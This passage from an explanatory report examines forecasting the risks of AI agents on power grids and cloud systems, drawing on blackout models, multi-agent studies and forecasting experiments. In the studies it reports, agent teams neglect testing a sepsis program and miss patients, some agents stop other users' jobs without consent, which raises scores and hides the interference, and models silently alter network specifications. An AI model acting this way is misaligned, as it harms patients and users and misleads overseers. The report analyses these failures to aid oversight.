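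Large blackouts also cause much of the total harm. With the same $\alpha$, blackouts of 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts are about four times rarer than those of 100 to 200 megawatts but ten times larger, so together they cut off about 2.5 times as much power. As with the model forest, a record of a few years will probably contain no large blackout, which makes the risk look smaller than it is.

### Why risk rises suddenly with load

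A simpler model, CASCADE, shows why failures multiply. It has 1,000 identical components with random loads. When one fails, it adds a small fixed load to all the others, and any component pushed over its limit fails too.

| Average load, as a share of the limit | Further failures per failure | Chance that nothing fails | Size of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.5 | 61% | Mostly small, with an exponential tail |
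| 80% | 1 | 37% | Roughly a power law |
| 90% | 2 | 14% | All 1,000 components fail in 80% of runs |

The threshold is a load of 80%, where each failure causes one more on average. Below that load, a cascade tends to die out. If each failure causes $\lambda$ further failures on average, a cascade that starts with one failure reaches about $1/(1-\lambda)$ failures in total. That total is 2 at a load of 60%, 3 at 70% and 11 at 78%.

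Suppose an agent's task is to send more power through existing lines. It raises the average load from 60% to 70%, and the operator sees cascades grow from two failures to three. A straight-line forecast for a 78% load would be slightly under four failures, but the model gives eleven.

Real grids are more complicated, and models of them differ in how suddenly blackouts grow as load rises. Dobson and colleagues report a sharp rise in average blackout size in a realistic 1,000-bus model of a European grid (a bus is a point where lines, plants or customers connect). The rise was more gradual in a 179-bus model of the western North American grid. An operator can't assume that a real grid has its threshold at 80%, or that small increases in load will give a clear warning.

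### When preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely

Dobson and colleagues also report an experiment on a standard 118-bus test network. They stopped overloaded lines from failing whenever fewer than ten lines were overloaded, to represent operators who had become better at handling minor overloads. Small outages became rarer, but large outages became more frequent once the grid had settled into its new balance.

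This happens because, in the slow part of OPA, lines get more capacity only after a blackout. A grid with fewer small blackouts therefore gets fewer upgrades while demand keeps growing, and it gradually loses the margin that would have contained a large disturbance.

Many developers give their grid agents the same task, relieving overloads. If a real grid behaved like OPA, a successful agent would reduce outages in its first years, and a forecast based on those years would be too favourable. A longer trial on an otherwise unchanged grid wouldn't correct the forecast, because the harm comes from the upgrades that planners no longer make. A utility could avoid this harm by continuing to upgrade lines that come close to failing. Dobson and colleagues note that engineers respond to near misses and simulated blackouts, though less strongly than to real blackouts.

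How far this applies to real grids depends on whether they settle into such a balance, which Dobson and colleagues call an open question. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) argues that there is too little statistical evidence that real grids organise themselves this way. A power law in the records doesn't prove that they do, since other processes, including highly optimized tolerance, can also produce one.

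The distribution of blackout sizes also depends on how a model makes lines fail. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) compares two rules. When all overloaded lines fail at once, blackouts tend to be either very small or very large. When lines fail one at a time, which is closer to what investigators find in real blackouts, large blackouts are smaller and less likely. Under this second rule, blackout sizes roughly follow a power law at intermediate levels of protection.

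Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues did, however, validate OPA on a detailed model of the western North American grid in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*. Of the two findings, the heavy tail is better supported because it also appears in the records of several countries. The effect of preventing small blackouts comes from simulation, so planners have reason to check for that risk but not to assume it will occur.

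### A grid where more and more operators use AI

OPA has no separate decision-makers who could adopt AI. Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues simulated a grid run by many operators and gave some of them abilities that AI might provide, in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. They adapted a game that Wang and three colleagues published in 2020.

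The game has two types of player. Generators decide how much power to produce and pay the cost. Load aggregators, which supply groups of customers, decide how much demand to take on and earn a benefit from it. A single function measures the welfare of the whole grid:

$$\phi=\sum_{i\in E}U_i(P_i)-\sum_{i\in G}C_i(P_i)-\lambda\left|P_D+P_{\text{loss}}+\sum_{i\in E}P_i-\sum_{i\in G}P_i\right|$$

Here $E$ is the set of aggregators, $G$ the set of generators and $P_i$ the power that player $i$ consumes or produces. $U_i$ is an aggregator's benefit and $C_i$ a generator's cost. The last term penalizes any mismatch between supply and demand, where $P_D$ is demand from customers outside the game, $P_{\text{loss}}$ is power lost in the network, and $\lambda$ is here a large penalty weight. Each player's own payoff includes the same penalty, so a move that raises a player's payoff raises $\phi$ by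 the same amount. Self-interested players therefore improve the grid, as long as they don't make mistakes.

The players do make mistakes, because they choose by a softmax rule, which favours better actions without always picking the best:

$$\Pr(a_i)=\frac{\exp[T\,u_i(a_i,a_{-i})]}{\sum_{a'_i}\exp[T\,u_i(a'_i,a_{-i})]}$$

$u_i$ is the player's payoff from action $a_i$, given the other players' current actions $a_{-i}$. A higher $T$ makes the best action more likely. If one of two available actions has a payoff 1 unit higher than the other, the player picks it 73% of the time when $T$ is 1 and 99% when $T$ is 5.

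At each step, the simulation randomly disconnects some players from the communication network and selects one player. If that player is still connected, it chooses a new action, and all the others keep their current ones. Tapia and colleagues tested four advantages for AI-enabled players, one at a time.

| Advantage | Difference from other players | Result as adoption grew |
|---|---|---|
| Wider choice | Considers every possible action, while others consider only those close to their current one | Good at low adoption, then a drift to a stable poor state |
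| Speed | More likely to be selected to reconsider | Rise to a stable state |
| Reliability | Half as likely to lose communication | Rise to a stable state |
| Better selection | Higher $T$ | Rise to a stable state |

In the main experiment, one, three, six, ten or twelve players of each type had the advantage. Tapia and colleagues also gave it to six players of only one type. They ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 steps.

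The best possible welfare was close to 0. When one or three players of each type had wider choice, the grid's welfare rose steadily to about −15,000 or −16,000, and it rose faster with three. With ten or twelve of each type it rose faster still, but more runs then fell towards about −4.5 million. In the version without AI advantages, no run that fell this low recovered.

Tapia and colleagues are inconsistent about how many adopters cause problems. They write that results were fairly stable with six adopters of each type, but they cite the graph for three of each. They also include the graph for six of each among those where the steady improvement broke down. So in this model, three of each type was safe, ten was too many, and six was probably too many.

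They attribute the drift to the size of the mistakes. A player limited to small changes can make only a small error, which the next player can correct. A player with the full range of actions may suddenly change its output by a large amount. The next player may be of the wrong type to compensate, may not be able to change its own output by enough, or may make another mistake.

More options can also make mistakes more frequent under the softmax rule. Suppose each inferior action is one hundredth as likely as the best one. The player then chooses an inferior action about 4% of the time when there are four of them and 67% of the time when there are 200.

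When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI-enabled players to small changes as well, but left their other advantages in place, the grid settled at about −970,000. That is almost five times better than the poor state but about 65 times worse than the best low-adoption runs. They suggest that a wider limit might recover some of the loss, but did not test one.

Some features of the model weaken the result as a forecast about AI. In Wang and colleagues' original game, every player could consider every action. Tapia and colleagues created the difference between players with and without AI by restricting those without it, so high adoption moves the game back towards its original form. Tapia and colleagues also could not fully replicate the original results. Their poor state resembles the equilibrium that Wang and colleagues found, but the good state near 0 was new, so the contrast between the two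 states may depend on their version of the program. They tested only one algorithm, and their model does not include line overloads or cascading failures.

The simulated numbers of adopters should not be applied to a real grid. But on a real grid too, a pilot with a few adopters can look excellent and still be a poor guide to what happens with many. Tapia and colleagues argue for studying several levels of adoption because early success may hide later instability. They recommend that humans oversee AI in critical infrastructure, or that AI be restricted to positions where its mistakes would matter less.

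### Teams of language models

The RAND players choose by a formula. Researchers have since tested whether language models that behave well alone also do so in groups.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%, and that alone would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445.

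Single agents and teams resolved this conflict differently. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran most combinations of model and team design about 30 times.

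On a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested teams only on the recommender would have expected Mythos Preview to be the safest choice for the sepsis task, where it had the largest gap. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator cannot use tests of a single agent to forecast how a team using the same model will behave.

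The researchers traced much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models. After the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the advantage fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The same behaviour explained much less on the recommender task.

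Peer review and a group chat did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any part of it. This brought the teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task, but Opus 4.6 still fell 8 points short on the recommender task. All the models came from Anthropic. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and cost, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gaps would be on tasks where those goals don't conflict.

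The agents in those teams all worked towards the same goals, but on shared infrastructure, agents may act for different people or companies. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, with up to five models per setting. It compared a team with one agent per user to a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other.

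| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5 team | Opus 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of completed work, as a share of the maximum | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Queue for software changes: value of released changes, as a share of the best plan | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

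In the fourth setting, a shared food order or travel booking, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did.

In the computing budget task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it, so an operator who watched only the overall score would have missed the problem.

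In the group bookings, agents often acted on old information. The message with the user's request was sent to the agent that made the final booking in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's working context when it booked in only 47% to 67%. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings unchanged, Opus 5 teams succeeded 46% of the time. When software blocked the final booking until the agent had read its messages, the teams succeeded 73% of the time.

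Other remedies worked only in some settings. A team lead helped with the computing budget, but allowing only a lead to make the final booking had almost no effect. Paliskara and colleagues also point out that systems that arise on their own may have no lead. If two companies' agents trade power or repair connected services, for example, nobody might be able to appoint one.

Neither study used a power grid or a live cloud platform, although the tasks involving the computing budget and the queue for software changes resemble work that agents already do for cloud companies. The results are good evidence that an operator needs to test the group of agents it plans to deploy, but they don't provide a standard correction for single-agent scores.

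### When agents make the same choice

Agents can also interfere with each other without communicating. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), people and language-model agents received the same message about what other drivers would do, and travel times depended on everyone's choices. Of 240 people, 129 had average journeys shorter than 60 minutes, but no agent did. Agents that use the same model tend to react to a warning in the same way, so each can make a plausible choice and still end up on the same crowded road.

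*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) separates this effect from the quality of each choice. Nine agents sent requests to two services, one able to complete six jobs and the other two. The groups often left capacity unused after all the agents had seen the same record of past successes. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the loss. In two of the models, agents chose each service almost as often with the same number as with different ones, but the group results differed markedly.

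For example, suppose each of the nine agents picks the larger service three times in four. If they choose independently, they complete an average of 7.4 jobs. If they always make the same choice, they complete six jobs three quarters of the time and two jobs otherwise, for an average of five. An operator who checked each agent's choices separately would see no difference between the two cases.

The same problem affects forecasts of rare failures. Suppose 20 substations each have a copy of the same agent, and each copy makes a serious error on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, three or more substations have errors on about 0.1% of days. If the errors always have a shared cause, all 20 have errors together on 1% of days. The error rate per agent is the same in both cases, but a grid that can survive the loss of one component is much less safe in the second.

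### Agents tested in grid simulators

Researchers have also put agents in control of simulated grids, often using Grid2Op, the software behind a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. The agent monitors how close each line is to its limit and can redirect power by changing how equipment is connected within substations. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that controllers trained by trial and error can be effective on such benchmarks. It treats human operators' ability to check the controllers' recommendations as a separate problem.

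These tests are often small. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) trained controllers, including one modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, on a grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and five generators. It used 1,004 recorded scenarios and set aside 10% of them for testing. This shows whether a controller can handle new scenarios on the same grid, but not whether it can handle a larger grid or a kind of disturbance that is missing from the recorded scenarios.

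Language-model agents have had similar tests. *Grid-Agent* (2025) tested models from OpenAI and Google on correcting unsafe voltages and overloaded lines in standard networks with 14 to 69 buses. The researchers created the faults themselves, so they knew what kinds of problems the agents would face.

*RestoreBench* (2026) gave seven language models a different task, with 46 cases on a 118-bus network where the power-flow calculation failed to converge, meaning it could not find a consistent set of voltages and flows. The agents had to change the grid until the calculation converged. Some attempts failed on the engineering, because the calculation still did not converge. Others failed because the agent proposed an invalid action, produced output the software could not read, or ran out of time. An operator's forecast has to allow for both kinds of failure.

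Success in a simulator can also be misleading. A power-flow calculation describes a grid that has settled into a steady state. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out that this cannot establish whether the grid would remain stable after a disturbance, and recommends that agents not make operating decisions. A more detailed simulation follows the grid from moment to moment, but *AgentiGrid* (2026) notes that completing the run doesn't show that the grid was stable. Someone still has to compare the voltages and other results with the required limits.

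An agent may also simulate the wrong grid. According to *PFAgent* (2026), general-purpose language models silently change a network's specifications even when writing code for simple power-flow calculations. Suppose a model enters a line's limit as 120 megawatts when the actual limit is 100. A plan that sends 110 megawatts through the line will pass the simulation's limit check but overload the real line by 10%.

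### Interactions left out of a simulator

Every simulator leaves out some of the ways in which parts affect each other, so even a perfect copy of the network's specifications would not remove the problem. OPA treats voltage as the same throughout the grid and leaves out the timing of events, so it cannot reproduce a blackout that spreads through rising voltage, as the one in Spain and Portugal did in April 2025. Running OPA a million times would give a very precise estimate of the risk of overload cascades but no information about the risk of blackouts like this one.

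Even the interactions a simulator includes are too numerous to check in full. In Discover's *Averting the Blackout of the Century*, Dobson said that forecasting blackouts in which half a dozen or more components fail would take longer than the age of the universe. A grid with 20,000 components has about 9 × 10²² possible combinations of six failures. At a thousand simulations a second, running them all would take almost three trillion years. OPA instead samples cascades at random, which can estimate how often large blackouts occur but can't rule out a particular one.

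A simulator's omissions are more dangerous when an agent optimises within it. Suppose an agent learns to reduce costs in a simulator that treats voltage as constant. Equipment that controls voltage costs money and brings no benefit there, so the agent learns to switch it off.

Omissions can also make a forecast too pessimistic, for example when a model leaves out an engineer who would notice a problem and intervene, or protective equipment that would contain it. But a simulator, like a model that learns from historical data, can match years of normal operation and still be wrong about an emergency. Real control rooms also face missing information, delayed measurements and tools that stop working. Al-Refai and colleagues list all three among the conditions that a reliable agent must withstand.

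Developers can add known problems of this kind to a simulator and test whether the agent can handle them. They can also compare simulators built on different assumptions, as researchers did with the rules for how lines fail. If the results differ, the forecast depends on an assumption that needs checking. Agreement between the simulators is weaker evidence, because two simulators that both treat voltage as constant will miss the same blackout.

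## How well people predict the effects of interventions

Researchers can use simulated systems to test people as well as agents. A psychologist can put a volunteer in charge of an imaginary town, record every decision and compare the result with that of a better policy. Field trials provide more direct evidence when the organisers ask people to forecast the results. In most of these studies, people overestimated how well interventions would work, but the size of the error varied widely with the feedback they had already received.

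### Planners of an imaginary region and town

In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner gave twelve people control of Tanaland, a simulated region of East Africa. They had the powers of a dictator and ten simulated years to improve the inhabitants' lives. In a typical game, described in Dörner's book *The Logic of Failure*, better farming and medical care soon increased both the food supply and the population, so the policy looked successful for the first few years. But food production grew roughly in a straight line while the population grew exponentially, and most games ended in famine.

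In a later experiment, students each spent ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. Some did far better than others. *Complex Problem Solving*, a review that Dörner co-wrote, reports that conventional IQ scores did not predict who would do well. The better mayors could stay calm and switch easily between analytic and more holistic thinking.

Neither experiment scored numerical forecasts, and the players were new to the job. The experiments are evidence of a particular mistake, fixing the immediate problem and overlooking later effects.

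### Delay and feedback in the beer game

John Sterman of MIT measured that mistake in a game in which four players run a beer supply chain. He collected 48 games and analysed the 11 with reliable records (*Modeling Managerial Behavior*, 1987, an early version of a paper published in 1989). The 44 players in those 11 games included students and business executives.

The players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each orders from the next one up the chain and receives the beer several weeks later. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week and an unfilled order costs a dollar, so players want to hold little stock without running out. They may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week, then eight from week five on.

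That single change caused large swings. Players ran short and raised their orders, then had far too much beer when it finally arrived. Orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never bought more than eight. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

Sterman found that a version of the same rule, with different settings, described most of the players' own decisions well:

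$$O_t=\max\{0,\;\hat{L}_t+\alpha\,(S'-S_t-\beta\,SL_t)\}$$

Here $O_t$ is the week's order, $\hat{L}_t$ the demand the player expects, $S_t$ the current stock, $SL_t$ the beer ordered but not yet delivered, and $S'$ a target. Each week the player corrects a fraction $\alpha$ of any shortfall and accounts for a fraction $\beta$ of the pending orders. The best value of $\beta$ is 1, but the players' average was 0.34, so they mostly ignored orders they had already placed.

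The same arithmetic applies to starting reserve power plants. Suppose a grid is 300 megawatts short of reserve, plants take three time steps to start, and the operator orders two thirds of the apparent shortfall at each step. An operator who counts the plants already starting orders 200, 67 and 22 megawatts, or 289 in total. One who ignores them orders 200 megawatts three times, or 600 in total, which is twice the shortfall. An operator with the players' average $\beta$ of 0.34 orders about 474 megawatts.

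Feedback makes this error hard to learn from. A player's large order empties the supplier's stock, which lengthens the player's own wait and seems to justify another large order. The players caused most of the swings themselves, but when Sterman asked them after the game to sketch what customers had bought, most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Many said they would have done better with better forecasts of demand.

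Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player the distribution of customer demand, and the swings in orders persisted. Uncertainty about customer demand therefore can't be the whole cause, and a better demand forecast won't correct the mistakes of a player who forgets pending orders.

### Forecasts made before field trials

In the beer game, researchers can infer players' expectations only from their orders. Some field trials have recorded forecasts explicitly, and the largest set concerns attempts to change people's behaviour. Many of these are nudges, which change a message or the way a choice is presented but leave people free to choose and hardly affect their incentives.

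*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) tested 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards on about 61,000 members of a gym chain. Of these programmes, 45% significantly increased attendance, by 9% to 27%. The control group averaged 1.48 visits a week, so the successful programmes added 0.14 to 0.40 visits a week.

The team also asked behavioural practitioners, public health academics and laypeople to forecast the effects. *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into The Cynicism Trap* (Shaywitz, 2022) quotes the team's conclusion that the forecasts were "9.1 times too optimistic". According to a reanalysis in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022), the 90 practitioners did even worse. They overestimated the effects of all 53 programmes and expected the average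 programme to add 2.5 visits a week, which would have raised weekly attendance from about 1.5 visits to 4. The actual gain was about one visit every six weeks.

The forecasts also failed to pick out the best programmes. Collins (2024), in *What we learn when we test everything*, points out that each programme had only about 1,000 participants and that the winner was statistically indistinguishable from around half the others. With results that noisy, even a forecaster who knew the true effects would not have matched the observed ranking perfectly. This failure is therefore weaker evidence against the forecasters than their ninefold overestimate, which noise of that size can't explain.

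*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a large trial of messages sent to patients about a COVID-19 booster. When 199 laypeople read the messages, they expected the offer of a free ride to and from the pharmacy to work best, but adding the rides brought no benefit. The US government had backed the same idea in 2021 through a partnership with Lyft and Uber.

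### The record behind a forecast

Government trials help explain where such expectations come from. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) obtained the results of all the trials run by two large US "nudge units", teams that use behavioural science to improve public services. The 126 comparable trials covered more than 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised take-up, such as the share of people who enrolled in a savings plan, by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

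Before publishing this, they asked 237 people to forecast both averages. For the journals the median forecast was 6 points, which was a little low. For the nudge units it was 4 points, almost three times the true figure. The error depended strongly on experience:

| Forecasters | Median forecast for nudge units (true average 1.4 points) |
|---|---|
| Researchers who had never run a field experiment | 5.0 |
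| Researchers who had run at least five | 3.5 |
| Staff of nudge units | 1.95 |

Nudge unit staff were not better forecasters in general. They expected an average effect of 3.3 points in the journal trials, far below the actual 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated from the trials it knew best. Academics knew the trials published in journals, which seldom publish null results. In the paper's final version (2022), DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between the average effects in journal trials and nudge unit trials to this selective publication.

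Knowing the right average also did not help the forecasters much with individual cases. When they judged 14 of the nudges one by one, their median forecasts correlated only weakly with the results, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Experience made little difference. A sample of 14 nudges is too small to settle how well forecasters can predict individual results.

Bowen compared forecasts from these and other studies with very simple rules.

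| Forecast | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits a week | 90 practitioners | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people after text messages | 24 professors and graduate students | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Extra take-up in 14 government trials, in percentage points | 237 forecasters | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a published psychology finding would hold up when repeated | 76 psychologists | 54% | 32% |

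In the first three cases, a forecast of "no effect" had a smaller average squared error than the experts' forecasts. Most of the programmes had some effect, but it was closer to zero than to the forecasts. In the government trials, for example, the average result was 1.6 points, so a forecast of zero is off by 1.6 points and a forecast of 5.0 is off by 3.4.

The last row shows overconfidence in the strict sense, because the psychologists gave probabilities of success. Those probabilities were 22 percentage points too high on average. The psychologists' Brier score was 0.31, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

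Bowen notes that researchers run trials on questions without an obvious answer, so these forecasts were probably harder than most, which is a reason to judge them leniently. Many decisions about agents also depend on hard forecasts, since an operator seldom needs a forecast for an action whose result is obvious.

### The trial of AI coding tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the AI evaluation organisation METR with 16 experienced programmers who maintain large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own work and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task.

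The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. AI increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After the study, they believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

For a task that takes an hour without AI, these averages correspond to a forecast of 46 minutes with AI, an actual time of 71 minutes and a remembered time of 48. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists expected a 39% reduction in time and the 54 machine-learning specialists expected 38%, even though Becker and colleagues had offered them money for accuracy.

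Although the programmers were wrong about the direction of AI's effect on how long tasks took, they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

Experience with the AI tools did little to correct the programmers' predictions, probably because nobody does the same task twice. A programmer who finishes a task in 71 minutes with AI doesn't find out that it would have taken 60 minutes without it. Screen recordings showed that with AI the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They may have noticed the time they saved on coding and searching more easily than the time they spent on prompting, waiting and checking.

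Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown. The sample was small, and the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, which left less for AI to add. Many other settings are more favourable to AI. For forecasting, the gap between AI's believed and measured effects on the programmers' speed matters more than whether AI sped them up or slowed them down in early 2025.

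### Later measurements

AI tools have improved greatly since then, and the slowdown has probably disappeared. In a second experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

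METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. A grid or cloud operator could similarly be unable to measure an agent's benefit once its staff will no longer work without the agent.

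In the second experiment, programmers could predict to some extent which tasks AI would speed up most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks.

People's own estimates are much higher than either figure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The respondents may not be typical, because most came from GitHub, academic directories, social media and METR's own contacts, and only about 2% of those contacted by email replied. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025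 trial.

Some of the reported gain is probably real. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) examined 5,305 sessions in which seven of its staff used a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, implying time savings of 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on the true gain, because people give agents tasks that suit agents, including some they would otherwise not have done.

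An individual's estimate can also miss problems that affect other people. For example, a programmer who finishes sooner may never hear about an incident that follows. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. These data come from ordinary work rather than a randomised trial, so other changes at the companies may explain part of the increase.

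### When experts forecast well

The most encouraging evidence on expert forecasts comes from an experiment on effort, in which participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes under different payments and messages. Academic economists saw the results of three conditions and forecast the other 15. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, found that the experts' average forecast came close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with accuracy. Experts were more accurate than non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the conditions.

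Bowen's reanalysis of the same experiment is less flattering. The typical economist did no better than a straight line drawn between the three known results. Both findings can be true because averaging removes some errors and leaves others. Suppose every forecaster shares a bias $b$ and also makes an independent error with standard deviation $s$. The expected squared error of the average of $n$ forecasts is

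$$b^2+\frac{s^2}{n}$$

If forecasters share a bias of 3 and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 4, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 25. The average of a hundred forecasts has an expected squared error of 9.16, of which 9 comes from the bias. Averaging works well when people err in different directions, as they mostly did in the key-pressing task, but it can't correct shared optimism like that in the gym study.

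In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. The forecasts overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast for a study was quite a good guide to its result. An operator could therefore use such forecasts to compare options, while assuming that the benefits will be smaller than predicted. Forecasters who were more confident in their accuracy tended to be less accurate, so it would be a mistake to defer to the most confident forecaster.

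Expertise only sometimes improved predictions. In that study, academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field did not help. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study with 1,034 forecasters, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of messages about masks better than laypeople did, but every group overestimated them. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study of climate messages, found that academics forecast changes in beliefs and policy support better than the public did. No group's forecasts of behavior were accurate compared with simple rules such as predicting "no effect".

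Some professions do much better. In the 1970s, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that US weather forecasters gave well-calibrated probabilities of rain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, proposed in 2009 that people can develop reliable judgement only if their environment is regular enough to predict and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback.

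Rain forecasting meets both conditions because forecasters learn the outcome within a day, hundreds of times a year, and their forecasts don't change the weather. People who intervene get poorer feedback, even when results come quickly, because they don't learn what would have happened without the intervention. Nudge unit staff had an unusual advantage because most of their trials included a control group.

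### What may apply in control rooms

None of these studies tested control-room staff, so their relevance depends on whether control rooms have the same causes of error. They certainly have delays, since some power plants take hours to start and water takes time to move through a network. But trained operators know about such delays, and their screens can show which plants are already starting. Sterman similarly says that company managers don't forget their own pending orders but often can't see those of their competitors.

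The beer game is therefore most relevant where several operators or agents respond to the same shortage without seeing each other's pending actions. If four agents see the same 300-megawatt shortfall and each starts enough plants to cover it, together they add 1,200 megawatts. Researchers could test experienced staff on this. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* lists simulations of a coal-fired power plant and a water distribution system among those that psychologists have used.

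Predictions about routine switching should not show the ninefold error found in the gym study, because the effect of opening a power line depends mostly on well-understood physics, whereas the effect of a text message depends on the habits and moods of thousands of people. Operators can calculate the new flows beforehand and see them on their instruments soon afterwards. Routine switching therefore comes close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions, but large blackouts do not, because an operator may face only one or two in a career.

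The finding that people extrapolate from the trials they know best is more likely to apply to agent deployments. An operator who learns about agents from vendors' success stories is in much the same position as an academic who reads only published trials. Forecasters can guard against this bias by starting from the base rate in a complete set of similar cases, a method called reference-class forecasting.

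METR's 2025 trial most closely resembles current use of agents because cloud operations are largely software work. Engineers who repair services with an agent's help could misjudge its benefit for the same reason the programmers in the trial did. A cloud company could test this by randomly choosing which low-risk incidents engineers handle with the agent and which they handle without it.

Even that trial did not test how well people predict the damage an autonomous agent might cause, which is the forecast that matters most on critical infrastructure. The programmers forecast only time, and they chose when to use AI and remained responsible for the code they submitted. Apart from the psychologists who judged whether findings would hold up, the forecasters in these studies mostly estimated average effects rather than the probability of failure. An operator who estimates that an agent's action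 has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage therefore can't correct the estimate by multiplying it by nine, or by any other factor from these experiments.

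## How well AI agents predict their own success

An operator who doesn't trust people's forecasts could have the agent estimate the probability that each action it proposes will succeed. Software could then let the agent proceed when the estimate is above 95%, for instance, and call an engineer otherwise. If the estimates are all too high by a similar amount, the operator can recalibrate them by lowering them to match past results. But if the agent is as confident about actions that will fail as about those that will succeed, no threshold will separate them.

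In an early test, described in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Anthropic researchers trained language models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The models did this well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task. An agent's success is harder to predict, because it depends on a long series of actions as well as on what the agent knows.

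### A test on 100 software tasks

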